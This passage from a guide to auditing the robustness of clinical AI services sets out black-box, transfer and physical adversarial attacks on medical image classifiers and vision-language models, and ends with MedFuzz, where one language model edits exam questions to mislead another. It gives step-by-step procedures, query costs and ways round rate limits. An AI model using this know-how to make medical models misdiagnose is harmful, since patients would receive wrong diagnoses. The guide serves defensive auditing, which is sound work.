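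Published settings can fail on a real service because image files round away very small changes. Ilyas and colleagues set σ, the size of the noise, to 0.001, which is about a quarter of one step on the 255-step pixel scale. A model on the tester's own computer accepts fractions of a step, but an ordinary 8-bit image file stores only whole steps. When noise of that size is added to an original file, only about 5% of the pixel values change, and the rest round back to their original values. The tester needs a larger σ and should save every image in the service's file format before counting it as an attempt.

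This fault is usually visible in a log of the run. If most pairs differ by exactly zero, the noise added to the input is too small or the service is rounding its scores. If F moves up and down without a trend, the noise in the answers is probably larger than the effect of the edits.

### Edits that the tester keeps or discards

SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack), which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs no gradient estimate. The tester supplies the image x, a step size s and a list of directions, each a pattern of changes at right angles to all the others. The tester picks a direction q at random and sends x + sq. If the score moves the right way, the tester keeps the change. Otherwise the tester tries x − sq, and if that doesn't help either, discards q and picks another direction. The attack stops when the label changes or when the tester runs out of directions or queries.

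Because the directions are at right angles to each other and have length 1, T steps of size s produce a total edit whose length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is at most s√T. A hundred steps of 0.2 therefore give a length of at most 2. The clinic's limit instead applies to each colour value separately. When each direction is a single colour value, a step of 0.2 changes that value by 51 levels out of 255. A tester limited to 2 levels has to clip every edit, and can expect to need more queries than Guo and colleagues did.

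Attacks usually need fewer queries when they use low-frequency patterns, which are smooth waves across the whole picture, than when they change single pixels. In an experiment on the photograph classifier ResNet-50, Guo and colleagues found that adding or subtracting the change lowered the correct label's probability for 98% of low-frequency patterns, compared with 73% of single-pixel changes. The median attack took 582 queries with low-frequency patterns and 944 with single pixels. But when they aimed for a particular wrong label, the low-frequency version failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the single-pixel version succeeded on all of them. An auditor with enough queries should therefore run both.

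A low share of accepted edits is the main sign of a failed SimBA run. Most directions should improve the score on an undefended classifier, so if only one in ten does, something between the tester and the model is probably hiding the edits' effect.

SimBA starts with no change and builds it up. Square Attack, from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, uses nearly the whole budget from its first query and then rearranges it:

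1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, adding either +ε or −ε at random to each colour in each stripe.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set the change inside it to +ε or −ε, again at random for each colour.
3. Send the result. Keep the square if it narrows the gap between the correct label's score and the highest other score, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat with smaller squares as the search goes on. In a run of 10,000 queries on an image 224 pixels wide, the squares shrink from 50 pixels a side to 3.
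5. Stop when another label takes the lead or the queries run out.

Square edits work well against many image classifiers because these classifiers scan a picture with small square filters, and a square edit can fill a filter's whole window. In one comparison on ResNet-50, the attack took 73 queries on average with squares and 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels.

Square Attack, with a budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, failed on no more than 0.3% of photographs for any of three standard classifiers. The median number of queries for one of them, VGG-16, was 1, so the opening stripes alone were usually enough. An auditor should record how often the stripes succeed by themselves, because an intruder who can't query the service could also add them.

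### When the service returns only a label

A tester who sees only "no finding" can't tell whether an edit has raised the probability of pneumonia from 0.08 to 0.3 or left it unchanged. Decision-based attacks avoid this problem by starting from an image that already receives the wrong answer and moving it towards the original image.

Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the simplest version. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong. At each step, the tester makes a random change that brings the image slightly closer to the original, and keeps the change if the answer is still wrong. The search stops when the image is within the perturbation budget or the queries run out. Guo and colleagues note that the attack's success rate is always 100% because its starting image already counts as a success, so a tester has to count only the runs that finish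 within the perturbation budget. They list an average of 123,407 queries for Boundary Attack, compared with 1,665 for single-pixel SimBA. *FP-ZOO*, a 2025 paper on a faster score-based attack, also says that Boundary Attack often needs hundreds of thousands of queries.

Part of that cost comes from throwing away every change that restores the correct answer. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use those changes as information about where the boundary between the two answers lies. Their algorithm takes the original image, a starting image with the wrong answer and a query budget:

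1. Find the boundary by binary search. Blend the wrong image with the original half and half, see which answer the blend gets, and keep halving the interval until the image lies just on the wrong side.
2. Make B small random changes u_b to that image and send each one. Write φ = 1 if the answer is still wrong and φ = −1 if it has become correct.
3. Average the changes, weighted by these signs: (1/B) Σ φ(x+δu_b) u_b, where δ is the size of each change. The result points roughly away from the correct answer. (The full version also subtracts the average φ, which reduces noise.)
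4. Take a large step in that direction, halving it until the answer stays wrong, and return to step 1.

B starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the round number, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, notes that HopSkipJump also did better than Boundary Attack with the same number of queries against several defences on images of handwritten digits.

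Chen and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 100 photographs. The table gives the median size of the largest pixel change, converted to steps out of 255.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, any wrong label | Boundary Attack, chosen label | HopSkipJump, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67 | 15 | 157 | 84 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 4 | 152 | 56 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 2 | 83 | 23 |

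With 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump could change the label of about half the photographs within 2 steps when any wrong label would do, but it was still far from being able to produce a chosen label. The chest X-ray service falls somewhere between these cases, because each finding has only one wrong answer, but the attacker doesn't have to produce one particular label out of 1,000.

For an attack that accepts any wrong label, Chen and colleagues create the starting image by blending the original with noise until the answer changes. A clinical service may reject a noisy film as unreadable, so another patient's film with pneumonia is a better starting image. The tester should treat a rejection as a failed edit. The tester should also have clinicians read the final image, because a search that ends early may leave signs of the other patient's disease in it.

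HopSkipJump works even less well with 8-bit files than the paired-query method does. HopSkipJump's published settings make δ, the size of each change, equal to the distance to the original image divided by the number of pixel values. For a colour photograph 224 pixels wide, each change is then thousands of times smaller than one 8-bit step, so nearly all of it disappears when the tester saves the file. When this happens, all or almost all the answers in a batch are the same. In a working run, the image sits on the decision boundary, so some changes restore the correct answer and others don't.

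### What the queries cost

A gradient attack with 50 pairs per step and 100 steps needs 50 × 2 × 100 = 10,000 queries for one image. At 0.2 seconds per query, that takes about 33 minutes. With a phone app operated by hand, a query might take 2.5 minutes, and the same attack would take about 17 days without a break.

The table applies both speeds to the published query counts.

| Attack | Queries per image | At 0.2 seconds each | At 2.5 minutes each |
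|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, any wrong label | 73 (average) | 15 seconds | 3 hours |
| SimBA, any wrong label | 1,665 (average) | 6 minutes | 3 days |
| Paired queries, chosen label | 11,550 (median) | 39 minutes | 20 days |
| HopSkipJump, any wrong label | 20,000 (budget) | 67 minutes | 35 days |
| Boundary Attack, any wrong label | 123,407 (average) | 7 hours | 214 days |
| Paired queries with noisy copies, label only, chosen label | 2.7 million (median) | 6 days | 13 years |

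These figures give a rough sense of scale but can't be used to rank the attacks, because the researchers used different models, perturbation limits and goals. Averages can also mislead, since they usually cover only the images on which the attack succeeded. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that on Inception v3, SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images where every compared attack succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

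An audit also needs many images. Testing a hundred images with 10,000 queries each would take a million queries, which would run for about 56 hours at the faster speed and nearly five years at the slower one. At the $1.50 per 1,000 queries that Guo and colleagues paid Google, those queries would cost $1,500. Their attack, SimBA, removed the top three labels from about 70% of their 50 test photographs with 5,000 queries, or $7.50, per photograph.

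Sending queries in parallel can shorten the wait. The 100 queries in one gradient step don't depend on one another, so if the service accepts them all at once, the 100 steps could take about 20 seconds. Most of HopSkipJump's queries can also be sent in batches. In SimBA, Square Attack and Boundary Attack, each edit depends on the previous answer, although a tester can attack several films at the same time. When queries run in parallel, the service's rate limit determines how fast the attack can go. Google Cloud Vision allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote, so 10,000 queries would have taken at least five and a half minutes.

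An auditor has time to run all the score-based attacks and HopSkipJump on a fast service that shows its scores. On a hand-operated app, even 100 queries per film take more than four hours, so the auditor can run little more than simple blind edits and attacks prepared on a surrogate model. The maker can remove this delay by connecting the auditor directly to the same version of the model. The auditor should then report both how often the attack succeeded over the fast connection and how long it would have taken an outsider.

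The arithmetic can also show that a threat model is badly chosen. The drug-trial attacker in the earlier example sees only labels and gets 20 queries per film. HopSkipJump uses 100 queries for its first estimate of a direction, so a decision-based search is a poor fit for that attacker. The auditor should use the 20 queries to test edits prepared elsewhere, or ask whether a persistent staff member would be limited to 20.

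### One pattern for many patients

All these attacks require a new search for every image. An attacker can instead use one set of queries to find a single pattern, called a universal perturbation, that causes errors when added to almost any image. Early methods for making one required the model's gradients, but *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification* (Koga and Takemoto, 2021) showed that confidence scores were enough.

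An extension of SimBA searches for one pattern that fools the model on a whole set of images. The tester adds a candidate pattern to every image and sums the model's scores for its original labels. If the sum falls, the tester keeps the change to the pattern. After each change, the tester shrinks the pattern to fit the perturbation budget. The search stops when the pattern fools the model on every image or after 5,000 rounds.

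Koga and Takemoto tried this on classifiers of skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays, using three network designs for each. They built the patterns on one set of images and tested them on another, with random patterns of the same size as a control. Most of the patterns succeeded on 40% to 90% of images. Success on chest X-rays stopped at about 50% because the patterns made the models classify nearly every film as pneumonia. Half the films already showed pneumonia, so only the other half could change label.

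Their patterns aimed at the most serious diagnosis produced it on 60% to 95% of images, much more often than random patterns did. Patterns aimed at a harmless diagnosis often failed. On retinal scans they did no better than random ones, and on chest X-rays their success ranged from about 95% on one network to no better than random on another. In these models, it is easier for the clinic to create a false pneumonia diagnosis than for the trial staff to hide a real one. An audit that tested only one direction could miss this difference.

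The search runs for 5,000 rounds with one or two trials per image in each round, so it takes one to two million queries for 200 chest X-rays and five to ten million for 1,000 skin photographs. After that, the pattern works on new images without more queries. An intruder who can alter films in a hospital archive but can't see the service's answers could therefore use it, if they could first build the pattern through an ordinary customer account. The models in the study were research classifiers based on standard networks from the 2010s, so the success rates are a poor guide to current products.

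### Medical models that answer in words

Score-based attacks also work on newer models that answer questions about images. In 2026, *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* reported attacks on two medical models from Google, MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, and on Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3-VL-Instruct 4B. ("4B" means about four billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.) "Zero-order" means that the search uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

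Such a model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a score for every token that could come next. The researchers could see these scores. They asked multiple-choice questions from MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical exam questions with images. When the next token has to be an option letter such as A or B, the letters' scores can be used like an image classifier's probabilities. The researchers searched for edits that lowered the correct letter's score, limiting the search to low-frequency patterns.

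The attacks changed more than 40% of the answers the models had initially got right, across images that included radiology, pathology and electrocardiograms. They worked better when the edits could change colours than when they could change only brightness. The brightness-only figures are more relevant for X-rays that a service stores in greyscale.

The test setting is very different from a deployed product. Clinicians normally see finished sentences rather than token scores, and without the scores an attacker would need a slower decision-based search. Real questions also don't usually include a list of options. If the model writes "consolidation in the left lower lobe" before the edit and "possible infection at the left base" after it, the tester has to decide whether the answer has changed. Developers also build products on top of MedGemma, adding their own instructions, image processing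 and filters. Exam questions may also make the models look weaker, because a correct answer that was partly a lucky guess is probably easy to overturn.

The result gives auditors a good reason to find out what the product's interface returns. Some developer interfaces return token scores that the screen in the clinic doesn't show. If an outsider can get these scores, the auditor should run a score-based attack on the product's real questions. The study's conclusion that keeping the weights secret is not enough protection holds for any service that exposes such scores.

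### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

A service can defeat one attack algorithm without making its model more robust. Suppose the X-ray service rounds its probabilities to two decimal places. Two queries with true probabilities of 0.081 and 0.079 both return 0.08, so the estimated gradient is zero and the image never changes. A SimBA tester also sees no improvement and discards one direction after another. HopSkipJump is unaffected because it doesn't use the scores.

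Random preprocessing has a similar effect. Some services shift or resize each image by a small random amount before classifying it, so identical files get slightly different scores. If these differences are ten times larger than the effect of an edit, the tester can average 100 submissions of each image to reduce the noise to the size of that effect. The 10,000-query attack then needs a million queries, but the randomness hasn't removed the adversarial examples. SimBA and Square Attack can also get stuck when an image gets a score so favorable by chance that no later edit beats it. The tester can detect this by resubmitting the best image so far to see whether it scores as well again.

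Rate limits and alarms triggered by many similar uploads can stop an attacker's search without changing the model's answers. Chen and colleagues expected such alarms to filter out attacks that need many queries. But an attacker might spread the queries over several accounts, or develop most of the attack on a surrogate model.

These measures have some value. If the attacker is a clinic limited to 1,000 queries per film, rounding may stop the attack, and the auditor can fairly credit the service with that. The rounding then has to be part of the robustness claim, because the maker could remove the protection by showing one more decimal place in the next version.

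An audit that uses only one attack can badly overstate a model's robustness. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran four black-box attacks on one classifier of handwritten digits, allowing each up to 10,000 queries per image and the same perturbation limit. The classifier still gave the right answer on 94.9% of images under SignHunter, another score-based attack. The figure was 75.8% under SimBA, 32.4% under Bandits and 2.4% under Square Attack. An auditor who had run only SimBA could have reported that three-quarters of the images were safe.

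Even with white-box access to the model's true gradients, projected gradient descent left 36.0% of the images correctly classified after 100 fresh starts. The cause was gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are too flat or misleading to guide an attack even though adversarial examples exist nearby. The researchers chose this classifier because it was known to mask its gradients, so most gaps between attacks will be smaller. Still, the result weakens the assumption that an attack with more access always finds more adversarial examples.

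An auditor should run attacks that fail in different ways. A reasonable minimum is one gradient estimate, one random search such as Square Attack, one decision-based attack and one transfer attack. If HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted label, succeeds where the score-based attacks fail, the scores are probably misleading those attacks, since an attacker who also sees scores should do at least as well. Variants of the same attack can also perform differently. Guo and colleagues note that some image transformations hinder Boundary Attack but not its low-frequency version.

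Plotting the attack's success rate against its budget reveals other faults. The auditor should extend the perturbation limit far beyond the one in the robustness claim. If the tester may change every pixel by 255 steps, the edited film can be a completely different film, so a working attack should succeed on practically every case. A curve that levels off at 60% suggests a fault in the attack. If the success rate is still rising when the query budget ends at 10,000, the budget was too small to show the attack's full strength. Chen and colleagues found that HopSkipJump was still improving on ImageNet photographs after 25,000 queries.

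| What the log shows | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Most paired queries return identical scores | Rounded scores, or noise too small for the file format | Larger noise, then a decision-based attack |
| The best image scores worse when resubmitted | Random preprocessing | Repeated submissions and averaging |
| Nearly all HopSkipJump answers in a batch are the same | Changes too small, or an image that isn't on the boundary | Larger changes and a new binary search |
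| Success depends heavily on the random starting point | A search that gets stuck | Several fresh starts per image |
| Random noise of the same size does as well as the attack | An attack that learns nothing, or a very fragile model | The same attack on a known-weak model |

The known-weak model in the last row is a positive control, a model that the attack should be able to fool. An ordinary X-ray classifier trained on public images, with no defences, is enough. The auditor first attacks it directly, and if that attack fails, the code or settings are wrong. The auditor then puts the same model behind the service's rounding, compression and random preprocessing and attacks it again. If the attack now fails, the auditor cannot tell from a similar failure on the real service how robust the service's model is, and should record the run on the service as inconclusive.

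## Attacks prepared on another model or through the camera

The intruder in the hospital archive can't see the service's answers, and the employee at the drug-trial site gets only 20 tries per film, so neither can run a long search on the service. They can instead search for an edit that fools a surrogate, a model of their own. Models that learn the same task often make the same mistakes, so an edit that fools the surrogate may also fool the service.

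### Preparing the edit

For the chest X-ray service, an auditor could prepare a transfer attack as follows:

1. Train several surrogate models on public X-rays, each with a different architecture (network design). The auditor could instead train them on the service's own answers, as the researchers who attacked MetaMind's classifier did, but that uses up queries.
2. Set one or two surrogates aside. On the other K surrogates, search for the edit δ that maximises (1/K) Σ L(Sₖ(x+δ), y) while no pixel value changes by more than ε. Here Sₖ is a surrogate, y is the correct answer, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the surrogate's answer gets worse. The auditor owns the surrogates, so can compute their gradients and use projected gradient descent (PGD).
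3. Try the edited films on the surrogates set aside. The search did not use these models, so their error rate is a rough forecast of the result on the service. Random edits of the same size serve as a control.
4. Save the films in the service's file format and send each one to the service together with its original.

The first three steps need no queries if the surrogates are trained on public data. Testing each edited film then takes one query, so 100 films take 100 queries, plus queries for the original films and for repeats that guard against random errors. The gradient attack in the previous section took 10,000 queries for one film.

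The trial employee could use 20 queries to try 20 different prepared edits. If each edit independently had a 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 64% of films. The true figure would probably be lower, because when one edit fails on a film, similar edits are likely to fail too.

### What makes an edit transfer

The black-box attacks that Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2018 were transfer attacks. All three classifiers used the ResNet-50 architecture and were pre-trained on ImageNet photographs before they were trained on medical images. For each black-box attack, the researchers trained a second model with the same architecture, used it to prepare the edited images, and then gave those images to the original classifier. The table shows how many images the original classifier still classified correctly.

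| Input | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD edits made with the model's own gradients | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD edits made on the surrogate | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch made on the surrogate | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

An adversarial patch is a visible picture that an attacker pastes over part of an image to fool the model, and the same patch works on almost any image. Ordinary patches, taken from real medical images that the model confidently assigned to the wrong class, did much less damage than adversarial ones, so covering part of the image explains only some of the adversarial patches' effect.

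The surrogates in this experiment were unusually close to their targets, sharing their architecture and pre-training. An outsider might have to guess both. Finlayson and colleagues thought the guess would be easy, because nearly all successful medical image models of the time were adapted from a few ImageNet networks.

In *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) studied how similarities between the surrogate and target models affect attacks. They attacked classifiers of retinal photographs, chest X-rays and lymph-node slides without querying them, using edits large enough to transfer well but still hard to see. Pre-training on ImageNet could greatly increase transfer, even between different architectures. The effect was largest where pre-training had improved accuracy most, so pre-training a classifier to make it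 more accurate may also make it easier to attack. Attacks were considerably weaker when the surrogate and target had learned from different data, and weaker still when their architectures also differed.

Bortsova and colleagues advise makers not to rely only on standard pre-trained networks and public data, and to keep design details secret. But secrecy is an unreliable defence for a medical device. Finlayson and colleagues expected most architectures to become public, because makers publish their methods to get them accepted.

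Bortsova and colleagues recommend that evaluations simulate several degrees of difference between surrogate and target. An auditor could do this with two sets of surrogates. The first would use public data and guessed architectures, as an outsider would. The second would use the architecture, pre-training and, where possible, the data described in the maker's documentation, as a former employee might. If attacks prepared on the second set succeed far more often, much of the service's protection depends on keeping its design secret.

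### Stickers on a phone camera

Some skin apps accept only photographs taken with the phone's own camera, so an attacker can't edit the file before the app receives it. In *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable to physical camera-based adversarial attacks*, Oda and Takemoto (2025) instead printed an adversarial pattern of coloured dots on transparent film and stuck it over the camera lens. The sticker affects every photograph until somebody removes it, and it resembles the protective film that many people put on their phones.

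In September 2024, the researchers searched the Google and Apple app stores for "skin cancer" and chose three apps whose developers claimed they used neural networks. DermoApp reports whether a lesion is a melanoma. SkiniveMD is for health professionals, and its developer states that it complies with the European rules for Class I medical devices. Blemish Types sorts lesions into seven categories.

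The researchers trained surrogates with 11 architectures on 7,000 dermoscopic images from ISIC 2018, a public collection. The surrogates' accuracy on the remaining 3,015 images ranged from 84.0% to 90.2%. The researchers then simulated a sticker as a set of blurred, translucent dots and adjusted each dot's position and colour to make a surrogate misclassify as many images as possible. Like the universal perturbations in the previous section, each pattern had to work on any image.

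They tested the patterns digitally before printing them. A 25-dot pattern made on ResNet-18 produced wrong answers on an average of 83.5% of images across the other ten models. Random dots produced wrong answers on 15% to 25%, about as many as the models gave without any dots. (The study's success rates count every wrong answer, including those that the model would have given anyway.)

The digital tests also show why a failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness. MobileNetV3, a network designed for phones, misclassified 89% of images with the pattern made on EfficientNet-B1 but only 32% with the pattern made on ViT-Base, compared with 20% for random dots. A tester who had tried only the ViT-Base pattern could have concluded that MobileNetV3 was fairly robust.

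For the physical test, the researchers displayed ISIC images on a monitor and photographed them with tablets fixed about 15 cm away. They used 100 melanomas and 50 nevi (ordinary moles) for DermoApp, and 20 of each for the other two apps, which took two to three minutes per image. Testing those two apps with each of 11 stickers and with the bare lens required 960 readings, or about 40 hours at one photograph per reading.

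The researchers photographed each image up to three times. For DermoApp and Blemish Types, they counted an image as misclassified if any answer was wrong. SkiniveMD's answers were unstable, so the researchers used its most frequent answer and broke ties by confidence.

| Melanomas misclassified | DermoApp | SkiniveMD | Blemish Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare lens | 33% | 60% | 15% |
| Sticker made on ResNet-18 | 83% | 85% | 60% |
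| Range across all 11 stickers | 70–86% | 60–85% | 50–70% |
| ResNet-18 sticker, only melanomas read correctly through the bare lens | 51 of 67 (76%) | 7 of 8 (88%) | 9 of 17 (53%) |

Oda and Takemoto summarise the success rates for melanoma as 50–80%. The last row measures the stickers' effect better because it leaves out melanomas the apps had already missed. The stickers hardly affected nevi. DermoApp misclassified 6% of them with the ResNet-18 sticker, compared with 8% through the bare lens. The stickers mostly pushed the apps away from diagnosing melanoma, which is the more dangerous direction for a patient. In Koga and Takemoto's digital attacks on research classifiers, the serious diagnosis was usually easier to produce, so an auditor can't assume which direction will be easier on a new product.

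Counting a lesion as misread after any wrong answer raises the error rates, because an app gets up to three chances to make a random mistake. This rule can't easily explain DermoApp's rise from 33% to 83% if the researchers applied it both with and without stickers. But it makes the table's last row harder to interpret. That row includes only melanomas that the app read correctly through the bare lens, and the app then gets up to three more chances to misread each one. It would misread some of them the second time even without a sticker. DermoApp changed its answer on only 1 of 46 initially correct nevi, which suggests that random errors were rare, at least for nevi. A second round of bare-lens photographs would have measured the random error rate for melanomas.

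The study also used random dots as a control only in the digital experiments. It compared the real stickers with a bare lens, so the physical results can't separate the effect of the optimised pattern from the effect of any tinted film over the camera. Differences between the stickers suggest that the film may matter. The pattern made on ViT-Base transferred poorly in the digital tests, averaging about 44%, yet its sticker caused the most melanoma errors on DermoApp. The MobileNetV3 pattern did about as poorly in the digital tests, but its sticker matched ResNet-18's on Blemish Types.

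Oda and Takemoto found in preliminary tests that different films gave similar success rates, and they infer that the dots matter more than the film. Trying a blank film and a film with random dots would have tested this directly. If a blank film also made the model miss melanomas, patients would be in just as much danger, but the weakness would be ordinary sensitivity to a dirty or covered lens, which the maker could try to fix by checking image quality.

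Several other limits make the percentages a poor forecast for a hospital product:

- A photograph of a monitor differs from a photograph of skin, and the researchers tested only one arrangement of light, distance and angle.
- The samples are small. For 7 successes in 8, a 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to almost 100%, and for 9 in 17 it runs from 28% to 77%.
- The apps performed unevenly even without stickers. DermoApp was right on 75.3% of images, although its developer reports 96.8%, and SkiniveMD was right on 57.5%.
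- A hospital product may receive files from a dedicated dermatoscope, which gives an attacker a different point of entry.
- The example photographs show only slight colour shifts, but the study reports no test of whether dermatologists would read them the same way.

An auditor can still reuse the method. For a camera-based product, the auditor would photograph the same lesions through a bare lens, a blank film, a random-dot film and the optimised film, taking the same number of photographs with each.

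### Models that answer in words

Transfer attacks also work on models that describe images in words. These models contain an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, and an attacker can use a public encoder as the surrogate. Both 2026 attacks below use versions of CLIP, a family of public models trained to match pictures with captions.

*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedFocusLeak, an attack for medical images. A language model first writes a wrong but plausible diagnosis. A segmentation program then outlines the part of the image that matters for the real diagnosis, and the attack picks ten square patches outside it. It edits only those patches until four CLIP models represent the image much as they would a picture that carries the false diagnosis. The search also tries to shift the surrogate's attention from the lesion to the edited background.

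Because the attack doesn't alter the lesion, it is easier to argue that the correct diagnosis hasn't changed. But the segmentation program has to find the lesion, and some images, such as pathology slides, have little background to edit. The attack also allows changes of up to 16 steps out of 255, eight times the billing clinic's limit.

Ghosh and colleagues tested their attack on 1,000 images, including X-rays, brain scans and skin photographs. A language model scored how far each answer moved towards a wrong but believable diagnosis. The attack scored 0.79 on the general-purpose model InternVL-8B, 0.68 on the medical model BioMedLLaMA-Vision, about 0.46 on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.39 on MedVLM-R1, another medical model. With a limit of 4 steps, the score fell to 0.33 on Gemini and 0.25 on MedVLM-R1. These scores don't measure the share of patients who would get a wrong diagnosis, and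 an audit would need clinicians to judge the answers. The paper also gives conflicting results for earlier attacks on GPT-5, so its claim to have nearly doubled the best earlier score is doubtful.

Attacks prepared on another model can also work on commercial models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited everyday photographs so that a model would describe a different picture, again with a limit of 16 steps. Their method, O-Attack, needs no queries while it prepares an edit and takes about four minutes per image on one graphics card. It succeeded on an average of 77.1% of images across ten commercial models. A language model judged whether the attacked model's description was close enough to the intended one.

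The table compares O-Attack with three methods that other researchers published in 2025. The last three rows use exactly the same surrogates.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 2.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| M-Attack | 29.1% | 42.8% | 38.2% |
| FOA-Attack | 35.0% | 50.2% | 48.3% |
| O-Attack | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.9% |

An audit using only AnyAttack would have made GPT-5.4 look almost immune. Nie and colleagues attribute much of their improvement to matching the target picture in several of a surrogate's later layers, rather than only the final one, as earlier methods did. They also switch off random parts of the surrogates during the search, so the edit depends less on the details of any one model. Even with a single surrogate, O-Attack averaged about 60% on six of the commercial models, while FOA-Attack averaged 46.2% with three surrogates.

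These figures can't predict how often an attack would change a diagnosis, because the study used no medical images. Making a model describe a different scene is a coarse change, while a false diagnosis may depend on fine details that general-purpose surrogates such as CLIP represent poorly.

The two studies differ on whether reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, protects against these attacks. Ghosh and colleagues think it helps because Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1 got lower scores than models that don't reason, but those models differ in many other ways. Nie and colleagues changed the reasoning setting within one model, GPT-5.5, and the attack's success rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high effort. Their study is the better test of reasoning itself, although it used everyday photographs. An auditor should attack the product with the reasoning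 setting that customers will get.

### A search with a guarantee

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, propose a transfer attack that, under certain assumptions, provably finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. It trains surrogates to imitate the service in the neighbourhood of one image, x:

1. Choose the 299 images most similar to x from a random sample of 10,000, and ask the service to label them.
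2. Train a small surrogate to give the same labels for these images and x. It must do so with a margin, meaning that half the gap between its top two scores is always greater than some number c.
3. Use the surrogate's gradients to find an edited image z that fools it within the perturbation budget ε.
4. Send z to the service. Stop if the service gives the same wrong label as the surrogate.
5. Otherwise, add z and the service's label to the training images. Limit the next search to a smaller region around z, whose radius is t times the distance between the last two attempts, and return to step 2. The published setting for t is 0.99.

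The guarantee takes effect at the first round n for which tⁿ⁻¹εγ ≤ c, where γ is the maximum rate at which any surrogate's scores can change with the pixels. By then, the latest attempt is so close to the previous one that the surrogate must give both the same label. That label is wrong, because the latest attempt fools the surrogate. The surrogate has also learned to match the service's label for the previous attempt, so the service must have mislabeled that attempt too, which makes it an adversarial example for the service.

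The proof assumes that the attack can fool the surrogate in every round, even as the search region shrinks. If the service had no adversarial examples within the budget, this assumption would eventually fail, because otherwise the proof would produce one. The guarantee therefore doesn't mean that every service has a weakness. A tester can check the assumption during the run, but a failure doesn't show whether the service is robust, because the surrogate only approximates it. Chistyakova and Pautov leave reducing their reliance on this assumption to future work.

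With a budget of 500 queries per photograph, the attack found an adversarial example for each of 100 ImageNet photographs. When the ResNet-50 target returned only labels, the attack used an average of 488 queries per photograph, 300 of them to build the first training set. It kept looking for closer examples after its first success, so finding just one may take fewer queries. The billing clinic could run this attack with its 1,000 queries per film, but the trial employee could not with only 20.

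The experiment is weak evidence for the guarantee. After the first 300 queries, the budget allows about 20 rounds, because the attack tries ten edited images in each. The guarantee can require many more. For example, if a change of 2 steps out of 255 is enough to fool the surrogate on one of its training images, γ must be at least c divided by 2/255, and the formula gives more than 270 rounds with the published settings. The successes probably came from an effective attack rather than from the conditions in the proof.

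The edits were also large. The stated search radius was 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 32 steps out of 255. The average edit on ResNet-50 was 0.153, which is more than the algorithm as described should allow. An auditor would have to rerun the method on medical images within the clinic's limit of 2 steps and train new surrogates for every film. If that run succeeds, the auditor doesn't need the theorem, because anyone with access to the same version can send the edited film and see the wrong answer.

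## Testing systems that read text and patient records

Many clinical services read text instead of images. A triage service, for example, might use a patient's message and medical record to recommend calling an ambulance, seeing a doctor that day or resting at home. It might also explain its advice in a paragraph of plain language.

For text, the perturbation budget has to be a list of permitted edits, together with a rule that the correct advice stays the same. Text has no counterpart to the pixel limit, because the size of an edit doesn't determine whether it changes the correct advice. Deleting "no" from "no chest pain" is a tiny edit that changes the correct advice, while a patient could rewrite the whole message in slang without changing it.

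The service's answers to the same input also vary, because language models usually choose each word partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. Software can compare two labels more easily than it can judge whether a paragraph of advice is dangerous, so a clinician has to read the answer or check the program that judges it.

### Misleading details about the patient

Ness, Matton and colleagues (2024), in *MedFuzz*, used one language model to attack another. They started from MedQA exam questions and added facts about the patient, such as income, country of origin or habits. Their instructions to the attacking model allowed only additions that appeal to stereotypes or medical misconceptions, and the correct answer had to remain obvious to a knowledgeable clinician. The search works as follows:

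1. The attacking model reads the question and its correct answer, writes a plan and edits the question.
2. The target model answers the edited question in a fresh session, explains its reasoning and gives its confidence in each option.
3. If the answer is still correct, the attacking model uses the explanation and the confidence figures to plan another edit.
4. The search stops at the first wrong answer or after five attempts.

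The confidence figures have the same use as the scores in a score-based attack on images, since they show whether an edit helped.

In one case, GPT-3.5 had correctly diagnosed sickle cell disease in a six-year-old boy. The attack added that his family was poor, used herbal remedies and came from a region where haemoglobin C, another inherited blood variant, is more common. GPT-3.5 then chose haemoglobin C. The original answer was still the best one, because the blood film showed the elongated, curved cells of sickle cell disease. But the family's origin is a real medical clue that makes haemoglobin C more likely, as Ness and colleagues acknowledge, so the example doesn't show that irrelevant details alone misled the model.

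A model may also change its answer because it was unsure to begin with. To test for this, the researchers had the attacking model write 30 control edits for each case they examined. These matched the attack in length and sentence structure but had harmless content. For example, the immigrant parents became researchers. The p-value is the share of control edits that raised or lowered the probability of a correct answer by at least as much as the attack changed it.

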